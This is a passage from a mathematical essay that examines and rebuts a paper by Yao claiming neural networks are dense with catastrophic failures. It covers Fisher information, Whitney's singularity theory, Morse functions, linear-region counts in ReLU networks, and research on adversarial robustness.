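where x is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the output be f(x) plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. For such a model, F is the average of ∇f ∇fᵀ, with derivatives taken in a and b. The gradient is (100, 0.01x), so F is diagonal with entries 10,000 and 0.0001. Their ratio is a hundred million, the top of Yao's range. Yet if b = 1, moving the input by a whole unit changes f by only 0.01.

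We can also bring the ratio to 1 without changing what the model computes. Set a′ = 100a and b′ = 0.01b, so that f(x) = a′ + b′x. The Fisher matrix for a′ and b′ is then the identity. *Pathological spectra of the Fisher information metric and its variants* (Karakida, Akaho and Amari, 2019) shows a similar effect in real architectures, where a common rescaling of the parameters stops the largest eigenvalue from growing with width.

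The eigenvalues of F can also be equal when the output is very sensitive to small changes in the input. Let f(x) = a·sin(1000x) + b·cos(1000x), with x distributed uniformly between 0 and 2π. Both eigenvalues of F are ½, but if a = 1 and b = 0, changing x by about 0.003 can move the output from 1 to −1.

If a network's first layer multiplies the input x by a matrix of weights W, then a network that reacts strongly to a small change in x must also react strongly, at that input, to a small change in W. Moving the input by δ has the same effect as replacing W with W + Wδxᵀ/‖x‖², because both turn Wx into Wx + Wδ. The change in W is no larger, relative to W, than δ is relative to x. Yao needs the reverse inference, from sensitive parameters to sensitive inputs, and the first two-parameter model is a counterexample.

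In the 2019 paper, Karakida and colleagues also analyse a matrix for changes to the inputs and hidden units. Its largest eigenvalue stays roughly constant as the network gets wider, while that of the parameter matrix grows. Most directions are still nearly flat, and a few are much steeper. The researchers suggest that the steepest might be related to adversarial attacks, but warn that this would need careful consideration. They also trained a classifier on artificial data and found that the largest eigenvalue of its parameter matrix approached zero as it learned the labels, whereas in Yao's account learning produces large eigenvalues.

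### What an input-space version measures

To study adversarial examples, we can take the derivatives in the definition of F with respect to the input x instead of the parameters. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this version, written F(x). A small perturbation δ changes the class probabilities by about ½ δᵀF(x)δ. By this measure, the most damaging perturbation of ℓ2 length ε points along the eigenvector of F(x) with the largest eigenvalue, λ, and its effect is about ½ε²λ.

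Researchers have used this matrix for both attack and defence. *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric* (2018) builds attacks from the matrix's top eigenvector. Shen, Zhang and Peng (2019), in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Suppressing the Largest Eigenvalue*, penalise the sum of the eigenvalues during training, which limits the largest one. They report that fewer attacks succeeded and that the network remained accurate. Wei and colleagues instead train on perturbations along the top eigenvector, and also report better robustness. Both defences are meant to reduce sensitivity to inputs through training, without changing the task.

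The ratio of eigenvalues is no more informative here than it was for parameters. Because the class probabilities add up to 1, a classifier with K classes has at most K − 1 non-zero eigenvalues at any input. For CIFAR-10, that is at most nine out of 3,072, however robust the classifier is.

The size of the largest eigenvalue matters, but it describes only the model's behavior very close to an input. Suppose a model with one input answers "positive" with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1000x)). At x = 0.03 the model is almost certain, and F(x), a single number here, is only about 0.0000001. Lowering the input by 8/255, or about 0.031, still changes the answer to "negative".

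The formula for F(x) does not include the true labels. If the model's probabilities change sharply near an input, that may be an error or a correct response to a real border between classes. Somebody has to label the altered inputs to find out which.

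## The argument from singularities

If adversarial examples do not show that tasks are unstable, Yao's conclusion needs another route from what networks can represent to what they do. Theorem 3.1 of Yao's paper offers one that assumes nothing about tasks. It concerns F_C, the set of functions that feedforward networks of complexity up to C can compute, and F_∞, the set of all smooth functions of the same inputs. (A smooth function has derivatives of every order.) The argument has three premises:

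1. As C grows, F_C becomes dense in F_∞, so networks come as close as desired to any smooth function.
2. By a theorem of Whitney's, the smooth functions with dense catastrophic points have measure 1 in F_∞.
3. Random parameters give a random function, and as C grows the distribution of this function converges to a distribution on F_∞.

Yao concludes that for any η > 0, once C is large enough, a random network has a catastrophe density of at least 1 − η with probability greater than 1 − η. With η = 0.01, more than 99% of large networks would have catastrophes at 99% or more of inputs.

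Premise 1 is a form of the universal approximation theorem and holds for suitable smooth units. Premise 2 misstates Whitney's theorem, and the conclusion would not follow even if it were true.

### A fold and a cusp

The derivative of a map at a point is a matrix that describes how very small changes in the input change the output. For a map from the plane to the plane, this matrix is two by two, and the singularities are the points where it loses rank because its determinant is zero.

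The map (x, y) → (x², y) has a derivative with 2x and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the determinant is 2x and the singularities form the line x = 0. The map folds the plane along this line like a sheet of paper. The points (3, y) and (−3, y) both land on (9, y), and nothing lands to the left of the crease.

The map (x, y) → (x, y³ + xy) has a cusp at the origin. Its Jacobian determinant is 3y² + x, which is zero on the parabola x = −3y². The map sends the point of the parabola at height y to (−3y², −2y³). As y passes through zero, this image point stops at the origin and reverses direction, so the image curve has a sharp point there. Every other point of the parabola is a fold. Each output inside the image curve comes from three inputs, and each output outside it comes from only one.

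*On the plane into plane mappings of hydrodynamic type. Parabolic case* (Konopelchenko and Ortenzi, 2019) restates Whitney's test for distinguishing folds from cusps. As a point moves along the curve of singularities, its image has nonzero velocity at a fold, but zero velocity and nonzero acceleration at a cusp. In the example, the velocity is (−6y, −6y²), which is zero only at y = 0, where the acceleration is (−6, 0).

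### What Whitney, Thom and Mather proved

Hassler Whitney proved in 1955 that any smooth map from the plane to itself can be approximated arbitrarily closely by a smooth map whose only singularities are folds and cusps. At a worse singularity, the Jacobian determinant must vanish, along with the velocity and acceleration of the image of the singular curve. These are three independent equations in the two coordinates of a point, so they generally have no solution.

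Folds and cusps persist under small changes to the map. For instance, replacing x² with x² + 0.1x moves the fold from x = 0 to x = −0.05 but does not remove it. In this sense singularities are unavoidable. They also take up no area, since the folds lie along curves and the cusps are isolated points on those curves.

Ruas (2022), in *Old and new results on density of stable mappings*, traces what happened next. A map is stable if every map close enough to it is the same up to a smooth change of coordinates in the inputs and outputs. Whitney conjectured that stable maps are dense among all maps, whatever the number of inputs and outputs. René Thom refuted this in 1959 with an example that has nine inputs and nine outputs. John Mather then proved that stable maps are dense exactly when the two numbers belong to a list called the nice dimensions. If the changes of coordinates need only be continuous,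 stable maps are dense in every case. (Mather's theorems cover proper maps, a technical condition on how a map behaves far from the origin.)

These theorems state that well-behaved maps are dense in the space of maps. Yao's argument requires singular points to be dense in the space of inputs, which no theorem of Whitney's states. The word "dense" in the theorems may explain the misreading. The paper's reference list contains no work by Whitney.

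Yao also cites a "determinacy theorem" of Mather's as proof that the computing resources needed to analyse a system near a singularity grow with the singularity's complexity. But neither the Mather article in the reference list nor his work on determinacy is about computing time. In the listed article, as Ruas explains, Mather proved that a condition called infinitesimal stability implies stability. His work on determinacy concerns when finitely many terms of a Taylor expansion fix the local shape of a map.

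### Critical points of a typical function

For a function with one output, such as a single score of a classifier, the singularities are the critical points, where the gradient is zero. The gradient of a smooth function is continuous, so if it is zero at points arbitrarily close to every input, it is zero at every input. A smooth function can therefore have topologically dense critical points on a connected region only if it is constant there.

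Typical functions are far from this extreme. A critical point is non-degenerate if the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, is invertible there. A function whose critical points are all non-degenerate is called a Morse function. For example, x² is a Morse function, but x³ is not, because its second derivative is zero at its critical point, 0. Adding or subtracting a tiny linear term makes x³ a Morse function, since x³ + 0.0003x has no critical points and x³ − 0.0003x has two non-degenerate ones, at 0.01 and −0.01.

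The same repair works in general. In *Analysis of the Geometric Structure of Neural Networks and Neural ODEs*, Kuehn and Kuntz (2026) state the theorem that Morse functions are dense among functions of n variables with at least n + 1 continuous derivatives on a bounded open region, even when closeness takes all those derivatives into account. In the introduction to his 1955 article, which Ruas reproduces, Whitney credits Morse with showing a version of this result, that a function with one output has an approximation whose critical points are isolated.

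Each critical point p of a Morse function is isolated because the Hessian H at p is invertible. Near p, the gradient at x is approximately H(x − p), which is not zero unless x = p. On a closed and bounded region, a Morse function with no critical points on the edge has only finitely many critical points. If there were infinitely many, they would have a limit point in the region. By continuity the gradient would be zero there too, so the limit point would be a critical point that is not isolated.

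With several outputs, the singular set can be larger, but it is still thin. Consider a classifier with ten scores and 3,072 inputs, the size of a small colour image. Its derivative is a 10 by 3,072 matrix with 30,720 entries. The p by q matrices of rank k form a set of dimension k(p + q − k), which is 27,657 for rank 9. The derivative must therefore satisfy 30,720 − 27,657 = 3,063 conditions to drop from full rank to rank 9. For a typical smooth map, Thom's transversality theorem implies that the inputs where this happens form a set of dimension 3,072 − 3,063 = 9. A nine-dimensional set in a 3,072-dimensional space has no volume, just as a curve has no area.

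More complicated maps can have more singularities. For typical polynomial maps of two complex variables, Ruas gives an exact, finite count of cusps in terms of the degrees of the two components. The formula gives 2 cusps if the degrees are 1 and 3, and 387 if both are 10.

None of this rules out ε-dense critical points. The function sin(1000x) is a Morse function, and its critical points are only about 0.003 apart. Typicality alone doesn't determine the spacing, so we have to examine a particular network to find out whether its critical points are this close together.

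### Typical is not the same as probable

Yao replaces "generic" with "measure 1". In this branch of mathematics, a property is generic if the objects that have it include a countable intersection of open dense sets. This is a topological notion of "typical", which can conflict with the probabilistic one.

The conflict already appears on the number line. The rational numbers between 0 and 1 can be listed as q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on. If we put an open interval of length 0.01/2ⁿ around each qₙ, the intervals together form an open set, which is dense because it contains every rational number between 0 and 1. Yet their total length is at most 0.01, so a random number from the unit interval lands in the set with probability at most 1%. We can repeat the construction with 0.001, 0.0001 and so on in place of 0.01, and keep only the numbers that lie in all of these sets. These numbers are generic, but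 a random number is one of them with probability 0.

A further difficulty is that "measure 1" has no default meaning for functions, because F_∞ has infinitely many dimensions and infinite-dimensional spaces have no counterpart of ordinary volume. Its meaning depends on the choice of a probability distribution over functions. Yao proposes the limit of the distributions that random networks produce, but does not show that this limit exists or that it gives probability 1 to the generic functions.

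Even if a limit had both properties, real networks might not, because they are all at a finite stage, and a property can be certain in the limit but impossible at every finite stage. For example, if we pick one of the numbers 1/N, 2/N, …, 1 at random, its distribution converges to the uniform distribution on the unit interval as N grows. A random number from the uniform distribution is irrational with probability 1, but the number we pick is irrational with probability 0 for every N.

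### Flat spots and sudden jumps

Yao describes singularities as places where a function's derivatives change rapidly, and infers that a tiny change in input there has a large effect. The definition of a singularity implies neither. For example, 0.001x² has a singularity at 0, but its slope changes very slowly there. A function can also be sensitive without having singularities, as 1000x is, since it multiplies any change in its input by 1000.

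At a singularity, the output is unusually insensitive to small changes in the input. On the crease of the fold, moving x from 0 to 0.01 changes the first output by 0.0001. Away from the crease, moving x from 1 to 1.01 changes it by 0.0201, about 200 times as much. For a function with one output, all directions are flat at a critical point, and a small perturbation δ changes the output by only about ½δᵀHδ, where H is the Hessian. A critical point is therefore not a source of fragility, though it doesn't guarantee robustness either, because a large Hessian can make the function steep a short distance away.

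*A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (Chemnitz, Engel and colleagues, 2026), a review that Kuehn and Kuntz co-wrote, uses two simple classifiers that show how critical points relate to decision boundaries. The first separates the inside of a circle from the outside by the sign of x₁² + x₂² − 1. Its only critical point is the centre of the circle, the point inside that is farthest from the decision boundary. The second uses the sign of x₂² − x₁², and its decision boundary is a pair of crossing lines. Its only critical point is where the lines cross. A tiny movement from there can change the answer, but so can a tiny movement from any other point on the lines, and none of those points is critical.

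The word "catastrophe" comes from a theory that Thom developed in the 1960s, which does describe sudden jumps. They occur when a system rests at an equilibrium and someone slowly changes the conditions. Suppose a state y settles at a minimum of the energy

V(y) = y⁴/4 + xy²/2 − vy,

where x and v are controls. The slope of V is zero where y³ + xy = v, which is the formula from the cusp map. Fix x at −3 and start at v = −2 with the state at y = −2. As v rises to 2, the state moves smoothly to −1. There the minimum vanishes, and with the slightest further rise in v the state jumps to about 2.

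The cusp map takes x and y and returns the v for which y is an equilibrium. This v varies smoothly with x and y, and the jump appears only when we run the map backwards, from v to y. A feedforward network computes its output directly from its input, without searching for an equilibrium, so this mechanism does not apply to its response to an altered image.

The argument could apply to training, in which the parameters move towards a minimum of the loss, a measure of the network's error on the training data. Yao cites pictures of loss landscapes, with their sharp valleys, flat regions and saddle points, as the practical form of the singularities in the theorem. But the loss is a function of the parameters, while Theorem 3.1 is about functions of the input, which can have quite different critical points. Bottman, Cooper and Lerario (2023) explain in *How Regularization Affects the Geometry of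 Loss Functions* that the loss of a deep network is typically not a Morse function, because its lowest points form continuous sets instead of isolated points. They proved that, for networks with smooth units, adding a penalty on the square of each parameter, with a separate generic coefficient for each, makes all the critical points isolated.

### Approximation does not pass on properties

Even if premise 2 were true and nearly all smooth functions were full of catastrophes, large networks could approximate all of them without having catastrophes themselves, because a function need not share the properties of the functions close to it.

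Polynomials, for example, are universal approximators, so they can come close even to functions that have corners or no derivative anywhere. Yet every polynomial is smooth. A polynomial that stays within 0.001 of a jagged function follows the larger zigzags and leaves out those too small to matter at that tolerance.

In 1931 Stefan Banach and Stefan Mazurkiewicz proved a theorem close to the one Yao needs, that the generic continuous function on an interval is nowhere differentiable. For each whole number n, their proof uses the set of continuous functions whose graph has at least one point from which no line to another point of the graph is steeper than n. Each set is closed, and it contains no open ball because adding a zigzag of height 0.001 and enormous slope to any function in it produces a nearby function outside it. The functions outside all of these sets are therefore generic. They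 have no derivative anywhere, because a function that is differentiable somewhere must belong to one of the sets.

So the typical continuous function is infinitely jagged at every point, but it is still continuous. The earlier proof of an error-free ball around a correct answer uses only continuity, so it applies even to a classifier with scores this jagged. If that classifier got one ordinary input right with a positive margin, its failures would not be topologically dense.

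Finite networks are not jagged in this way. Kuehn and Kuntz note that, by the chain rule, a network has at least as many continuous derivatives as the units it is composed of have. A ReLU network is linear except at its kinks, and its slope never exceeds its finite Lipschitz constant. All these networks are therefore among the atypical continuous functions that are differentiable somewhere, even though they can approximate any continuous function that is differentiable nowhere. A network needs steeper slopes to follow a more jagged target more closely, so it matters how jagged the target is, and the genericity theorem does not establish that.

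A restricted family can also lack the kinds of singularity typical of maps in general. Konopelchenko and Ortenzi studied plane maps from a type of equation used in fluid dynamics. None of these maps has an ordinary cusp, because two of the three conditions in Whitney's count always hold at the same time.

### The singularities of actual networks

Mathematicians can also study the networks directly. Kuehn and Kuntz did this for fully connected feedforward networks with one output and n inputs. They assume that each unit's activation function is strictly increasing or strictly decreasing and has two continuous derivatives, as the common sigmoid, tanh and softplus functions do. The result depends on how the widths of the layers change from input to output:

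| Widths of the layers | Critical points |
|---|---|
| Never increase | None, if all weight matrices have full rank |
| Rise to at least n + 1, then fall, with level stretches allowed | All non-degenerate, for almost all weights |
| Fall and later rise again (a bottleneck) | None, non-degenerate or degenerate, depending on the case |

"Almost all" here means all except a set of volume zero in the space of weights. So if we draw the weights of a network in the second row from any distribution with a density, its critical points are isolated with probability 1, however large the network is. Theorem 3.1 requires a statement about probability like this one, but in the opposite direction.

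The result for narrowing networks comes from the chain rule. The gradient is a product of weight matrices and diagonal matrices of slopes. This product cannot be zero because the slopes are never zero, all the matrices have full rank, and the layers never widen. For networks that widen first, the proof shows that small changes to the parameters can move the gradient in every direction, so degenerate critical points occur only for exceptional parameter values. For example, v₁x² + v₂x is a Morse function unless v₁ = v₂ = 0.

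The theorems also apply to each score of a classifier that outputs several. If the classifier's last layer is linear, they also apply to the difference between two scores, since that difference is the output of a network with the same hidden layers.

Degenerate critical points can form continuous sets, but these need not be large. One of Kuehn and Kuntz's examples has two inputs and computes

2 ln(1 + e^(x₁+2x₂)) − ln(1 + e^(2x₁+4x₂)).

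Its graph is a long ridge, with critical points along the top on the line x₁ + 2x₂ = 0, because the network's output depends only on x₁ + 2x₂. Its first weight matrix has rank 1 instead of 2, and the set of such matrices itself has volume zero in the space of possible weight matrices.

Kuehn and Kuntz found a link between singularities and expressive power. A function without critical points has no local minimum, so it cannot closely approximate the bowl x₁² + x₂². On a disc of radius r, it differs from the bowl by at least r²/2 somewhere. Apart from those with exceptional weights, networks whose layers never widen have no critical points, so they are not universal approximators. Expressive power therefore requires the ability to form critical points, but the bowl needs only one, at its bottom, where the output is least sensitive to the input.

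Chemnitz and colleagues report matching results for neural ODEs, which replace the stack of layers with a differential equation that acts as the limit of infinitely many layers. If the equation has no more dimensions than the input, and the linear layers before and after it have full rank, the network has no critical points. If the equation has more dimensions than the input, the critical points are non-degenerate for almost all weights in those linear layers.

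These theorems do not cover ReLU networks, which have no derivative at their kinks and can be flat over whole regions. In a flat region, every point is critical and the output does not change. For ReLU networks, Yao uses a different argument, which treats the kinks as the catastrophes.

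## The argument from counting linear regions

Yao holds that kinks are the points of failure. If so, a ReLU network with more linear regions has more failures. Mathematicians have worked out how many regions a network can have. The argument is weak where it equates kinks with failures, because the output does not jump at a kink.

### How a network cuts up its inputs

A unit in the first layer outputs max(0, w·x + b). It is "off", with an output of zero, where w·x + b is negative, and "on" where it is positive. The boundary between the two, where w·x + b = 0, is a line if the input has two dimensions, a plane if it has three, and a hyperplane if it has more. Together, the units' boundaries cut the input space into pieces.

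Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, give the largest possible number of pieces for one layer of N units and d inputs as the sum of the binomial coefficients (N choose j) for j from 0 to d. With 100 units and two inputs, that is 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051. The network reaches this maximum if no two of the lines are parallel and no three meet at a point.

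Depth can raise the number enormously, because each layer can fold the space that the next one cuts. Consider

t(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − 1/2),

which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. It folds the unit interval in half and stretches it back to full length. Both 0.2 and 0.8 land on 0.4, so whatever the next layer does at 0.4 happens at both places. Applying t ten times in a row takes 20 units and produces 2¹⁰ = 1,024 linear pieces, whereas a single layer of 20 units produces at most 21.

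Montúfar and colleagues fold each input separately in this way. Their lower bound implies that a network with two inputs and ten layers of ten units can produce at least 210 trillion regions, while the same 100 units in one layer can produce at most 5,051. Any ReLU network with N units can have at most 2ᴺ regions, because each region corresponds to a different pattern of units being on or off.

All these numbers describe what a network can do with well-chosen weights. A network of any size can have just one region, for instance if all its weights are zero.

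### The density formulas

Yao defines the catastrophe density ρ as the share of the input space that is catastrophic for a perturbation of size δ, and gives three bounds. In the bounds, C is the network's complexity, N is its number of neurons, d is the number of inputs, R is the radius of the input region, and α and the c's are constants.

| Theorem | Bound |
|---|---|
| 3.3 | safe share ≤ exp(−αC/δᵈ) |
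| 5.1 | ρ ≥ 1 − exp(−S), where S is the sum over k from 1 to d of (N choose k)·cₖ·(δ/R)^(d−k+1) |
| 5.3 | ρ ≥ 1 − exp(−αC/δ^(d−1)) |

We can check the formulas on a simple network with two inputs and one layer of 100 units, whose kinks are 100 random lines across a disc of radius 1. If each line has a uniformly random direction and distance from the centre, it passes within δ of a given point with probability δ. (Points at the very edge are a slight exception.) The share of the disc within δ of a kink is therefore 1 − (1 − δ)¹⁰⁰ on average, which is 63% for δ = 0.01 and 1% for δ = 0.0001. We can count every point within δ of a kink as a catastrophe, which is the assumption most favourable to the formulas.

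Yao's worked example uses the same values, with 100 neurons, two inputs, R = 1 and δ = 0.01, and arrives at a density of 0.43. This does not follow from Theorem 5.1, which has (δ/R)² in the term for single lines and δ/R in the term for crossings. The example swaps these exponents, which is correct because a strip along a line has an area proportional to δ and a disc around a crossing has an area proportional to δ². Yao does not state the constants. If they are equal, each must be about 0.38 to give 0.43, and with these constants the theorem as written gives a density above 0.99999.

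Theorem 5.3 gives a third answer for the same network. With two inputs, α is about 0.347, so the exponent is 0.347 × 100/0.01, or about 3,470, and the theorem's lower bound on the density is within 10 to the power −1,500 of 1. But with the random lines, 37% of the disc is more than 0.01 from any kink, so the bound is false even if every kink counts as a catastrophe.

The underlying mistake is putting δ in the denominator, which implies that smaller perturbations are more dangerous. Any change of at most 0.0001 is also a change of at most 0.01, so allowing only the smaller changes cannot create new failures. For a continuous function on a closed and bounded region and any given change in output, the density must even reach zero once δ is small enough, because uniform continuity guarantees that no perturbation that small can cause that change. Theorem 3.3 has the same fault. Yao derives its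 factor 1/δᵈ from the volume of a ball of radius δ, but that volume is proportional to δᵈ.

The "safe" complexity of 0.000028 also comes from Theorem 5.3. Because of the misplaced δ, the formula permits larger networks when they must withstand larger perturbations. For two inputs and a density of 1%, it would permit even one neuron only if δ reached about 35, although no two points in a disc of radius 1 are more than 2 apart. A direct calculation gives a more sensible limit of seven neurons. Each neuron's line puts at most 0.13% of the disc within 0.001 of a kink, so a network of that size always meets the 1% standard.

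The formulas also omit ε, the size of the output change that is supposed to count as catastrophic. If we divide all of a network's scores by a million, every kink stays where it was and every input keeps its predicted class. The formulas give the same density as before, even though the scores are now a million times less sensitive.

Yao's "depth amplification" theorem gives the density for a network with L layers as ρᴸ plus unspecified "interaction terms", where ρ is the density for a single layer. Since ρ is less than 1, ρᴸ shrinks as layers are added. With ρ = 0.43 and ten layers, it is about 0.0002. If each layer failed independently and one failure were enough to make the network fail, the density would be 1 − (1 − ρ)ᴸ, or about 0.996, but Yao doesn't derive this or any other formula that grows with depth.

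The argument would fail even with correct algebra, because it could at best estimate how much of the input space lies close to a kink. We would still need to know how the function behaves there.

### Many kinks, gentle slope

Consider a network with one input and N units that computes

f(x) = (1/N)·[max(0, x) + max(0, x − 1/N) + … + max(0, x − (N − 1)/N)].

Each unit switches on at its own kink and adds 1/N to the slope, so between 0 and 1 the graph has N straight pieces whose slopes rise in equal steps from 1/N to 1. As N grows, the graph approaches the smooth curve x²/2, and the largest gap between them is 1/(2N).

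With N = 100, every point is within 0.01 of a kink, so for δ = 0.01 the whole interval would be catastrophic on Yao's view. But the slope is at most 1, so moving the input by 0.01 changes the output by at most 0.01. With a million units, every point is within a millionth of a kink, and the slope is still at most 1. As kinks are added, the slope changes less at each one, and the function becomes smoother.

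We can turn f into a classifier that outputs "high" when f(x) exceeds 1/8, a threshold f crosses at about x = 1/2. The input 0.9 is then about 0.4 from the decision boundary, whether the network has a hundred units or a million.

Extra linear regions can even remove errors. Montúfar and colleagues trained two classifiers with 20 hidden units each, one with a single hidden layer and one with two layers of ten. The deeper classifier had a decision boundary with more linear pieces, which followed the desired curve more closely and avoided errors that the shallow one made.

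### Steep slope, no kinks

A linear model can be fragile even though it has no kinks. Suppose it takes a small colour image of 3,072 numbers, gives each a weight of 0.05 or −0.05, and answers according to the sign of the weighted sum, or score. An attacker can raise every number that has a positive weight by 8/255 and lower every other number by 8/255. Each change moves the score by only about 0.0016 (0.05 × 8/255), but all the changes move it in the same direction, for a total of about 4.8. If the signs of the changes were random, their effects would mostly cancel, and the score would typically move by about 0.09.

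*Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) starts from an exact formula for the smallest change that alters a linear model's answer. In the ℓ∞ norm, this change is the absolute value of the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights. Here that sum is 153.6, so an image with a score of 2 changes class after a perturbation of 0.013, or a little over three brightness steps. The smallest change depends only on the score and the slope. Networks with random weights can be fragile for much the same reason.

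The decision boundary between two classes is flat inside each linear region and can bend only at the kinks, so an intricate boundary needs many regions. But a flat boundary can also pass very close to the data, as it does for the linear model.

### How close real networks come to a kink

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, proved that in a network with random weights, the average number of linear regions along a line segment grows in proportion to the number of neurons, not exponentially with depth. The weighted sum inside a typical unit does not oscillate much along a line, so it crosses zero only a few times and the unit adds only a few kinks. The folding constructions need precisely tuned weights. When Hanin and Rolnick added modest random noise to the weights of a network that computes a sawtooth function with exponentially many teeth, most of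 the teeth disappeared.

They then trained fully connected networks on the MNIST digits to a test accuracy of 95–98%. The number of regions along lines through the data began close to the number of neurons. It fell slightly early in training, then recovered, and stayed within a small factor of its starting value over all 20 passes through the data.

They also measured the average distance from an input to the nearest kink, which stayed between about 0.4/n and 1.5/n, where n is the number of neurons. For a network with three layers of 64 units, that is between 0.002 and 0.008 in the ℓ2 norm. Changing all 784 pixels of a digit by 8/255 moves the input by 0.88 in the same norm, more than a hundred times as far. So Yao is right that kinks are ε-dense around real data at the usual radii, and that they get closer together as networks grow.

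Random noise also moves an input across boundaries between linear regions, but it harms image classifiers less than adversarial perturbations of the same size. Crossing these boundaries is therefore not enough to explain the harm that adversarial perturbations cause.

Hanin and Rolnick call the distance to the nearest kink a heuristic lower bound on the distance to an adversarial example, because two inputs in the same linear region are unlikely to be classified differently. Even if the heuristic holds, a network with nearby kinks can still be robust, since a lower bound of 0.002 is consistent with the nearest adversarial example being at 0.002 or at 2. The heuristic can also fail, as it does for the linear model, where all inputs share one region, including those classified differently.

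The number of regions also varies widely among networks that are about equally useful, which doesn't fit well with the idea that expressive power, usefulness and kink density rise together. Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, trained the same architecture with seven training objectives and counted the regions on a plane through three data points. On FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, an ordinary classifier reached 80% accuracy with 78,178 regions. A network trained to place pictures of the same class close together reached 82% with 41,413, and SimCLR, a method that learns without labels, reached 76% with 8,080. On MNIST the ordinary classifier had both the most regions and the best accuracy, but the relation was loose there too. A method called MoCo produced twice as many regions as SimCLR, but its accuracy was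 17 percentage points lower.

### Kink density and average slope

Kinks near the data can still carry information about robustness. In *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, Patel and Montúfar (2025) define a network's local complexity as the average density of kinks around its data. They add a little random noise to each unit's constant term and average over the noise, so that the measure doesn't depend on the exact position of each kink.

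In their formula, each unit contributes the steepness of its weighted sum at the input, multiplied by the probability density that the noise puts its kink exactly there. Units that cannot affect the output at that input contribute nothing. Slope is therefore part of the measure, and this is what lets Patel and Montúfar connect it to the slope of the whole network. They define total variation as the average length of the network's gradient over the data, and prove that

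a·(total variation)/M − (correction terms) ≤ local complexity,

where a is a constant that depends on the noise and the number of layers, and M is the largest Lipschitz constant of the parts of the network that follow each layer. If M and the corrections are small, a network with few kinks near its data must have a gentle average slope there.

Yao needs the opposite implication, that many kinks imply a steep slope, and the network that approximates x²/2 shows that this is false. Even the proved implication can be uninformative. The linear model computes the same scores as max(0, w·x + 1000) − 1000, a ReLU network whose single kink is far from every image. This network has a steep slope but practically zero local complexity, so the bound can hold only because of its correction terms.

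Patel and Montúfar also prove a direct link between total variation and adversarial examples, but only for networks with one input. Suppose the score at a point is greater than γ and the probability density of the data is at least c everywhere within distance ε. For an adversarial example to exist within ε, the score would have to fall by more than γ, which would add more than c·γ to the total variation. No such example exists if the total variation is at most c·γ. With 3,072 inputs, the path to an adversarial example is a line with no volume, so the average slope can stay small even if the path is steep.

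### Kinks that move away from the data

Training can rearrange the kinks without changing the size of the network. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, tracked the kinks near individual images during training, continuing long after accuracy had leveled off. They surrounded each image with a small frame of points, passed the points through the network, and counted the units that were on at some points and off at others.

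The count usually fell at first, rose while the networks fitted their training data, and then fell again. During the second fall, the networks became more robust. A ResNet18, a standard image network, began to resist attacks on CIFAR-10 after about 10,000 training steps, and by 200,000 steps it was almost as accurate on attacked images as on unaltered ones. Hanin and Rolnick had also seen a fall followed by a rise, but their training runs were probably too short to reach the second fall.

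Late in the training of a four-layer network on MNIST, Humayun and colleagues found that the kinks remained but were concentrated near the decision boundary, where the network's answer has to change. They compared squares of equal area in slices of the input space. Two squares near the boundary contained 123,156 and 88,362 linear regions, while two squares away from it contained 33,273 and 32,018, so the regions there were larger. This concentration began earlier in wider or deeper networks, whereas Yao holds that every gain in capability creates a denser field of failures.

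The networks in these experiments had no batch normalization, a common technique that rescales each unit's weighted sums using their average and spread over a batch of data. Batch normalization keeps kinks close to the data, and when Humayun and colleagues added it, the late gain in robustness was absent or much delayed. Most of their attacks followed the network's gradient, and Patel and Montúfar point out that such attacks work less well where the gradient is small. Some of the measured robustness may therefore reflect weak attacks, although accuracy also rose under AutoAttack, a stronger collection of attacks, in the setting where Humayun's group tried it.

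In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) used AutoAttack throughout and found the same pattern in image classifiers and language models. For the language models, they perturbed the lists of numbers that represent words or characters, not the text itself. They attribute the movement of the kinks to "massive activations", a few values inside a network that grow far larger than the rest.

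If a layer receives the values v, the kink of a unit with weights w and bias b lies at a distance of |w·v + b|/‖w‖ from v. For v = (1000, 1), w = (0.1, 1) and b = 0, the distance is about 100, but it falls to about 1 if we replace the 1000 with zero. One huge value can therefore put v far from every kink in the layer, as long as each unit gives that value enough weight.

To test this, Fahradyan and colleagues set the four or six largest values to zero in three trained networks and, for comparison, set the same number of randomly chosen values to zero. They counted the kinks near the data and measured the share of predictions that stayed the same under attack.

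| Network | Kinks near data: intact | Largest values zeroed | Random values zeroed | Unchanged predictions: intact | Largest values zeroed | Random values zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Tiny (images) | 47.6 | 62.0 | 47.2 | 39.8% | 21.9% | 38.8% |
| Small GPT (text) | 11.7 | 43.1 | 11.6 | 59.4% | 2.0% | 57.3% |
| Pythia 160M (text) | 2,483 | 3,256 | 2,518 | 6.6% | 1.0% | 6.1% |

Removing the largest values brought the kinks back and made predictions less stable, which fits the idea that kinks near the data do harm. But it also damaged the networks in other ways. The small GPT's accuracy on unaltered text fell from 63% to 26%, so the experiment cannot show how much of the instability came from the kinks.

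### Large regions make robustness easier to prove

Linear regions are most clearly useful for proving that small changes to a particular input cannot change the network's answer. Croce and colleagues compute the distance from the input to the nearest edge of its linear region, and the distance at which the answer would change if that region's linear function applied everywhere. If the edge is closer, the answer cannot change before the input reaches it, so the distance to the edge is a guaranteed safe radius. If the answer would change before the edge, the second distance is exactly the size of the smallest successful perturbation.

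The tent function, which has kinks at 0, 1 and 2 and decision boundaries at 1/2 and 3/2, illustrates both cases. The input 1.3 is 0.3 from the nearest kink and 0.2 from the nearest decision boundary, so the method returns the exact answer, 0.2. The input 1.1 is only 0.1 from a kink, so the method guarantees robustness only up to 0.1, although the classifier is robust up to 0.4, the distance to the nearest decision boundary.

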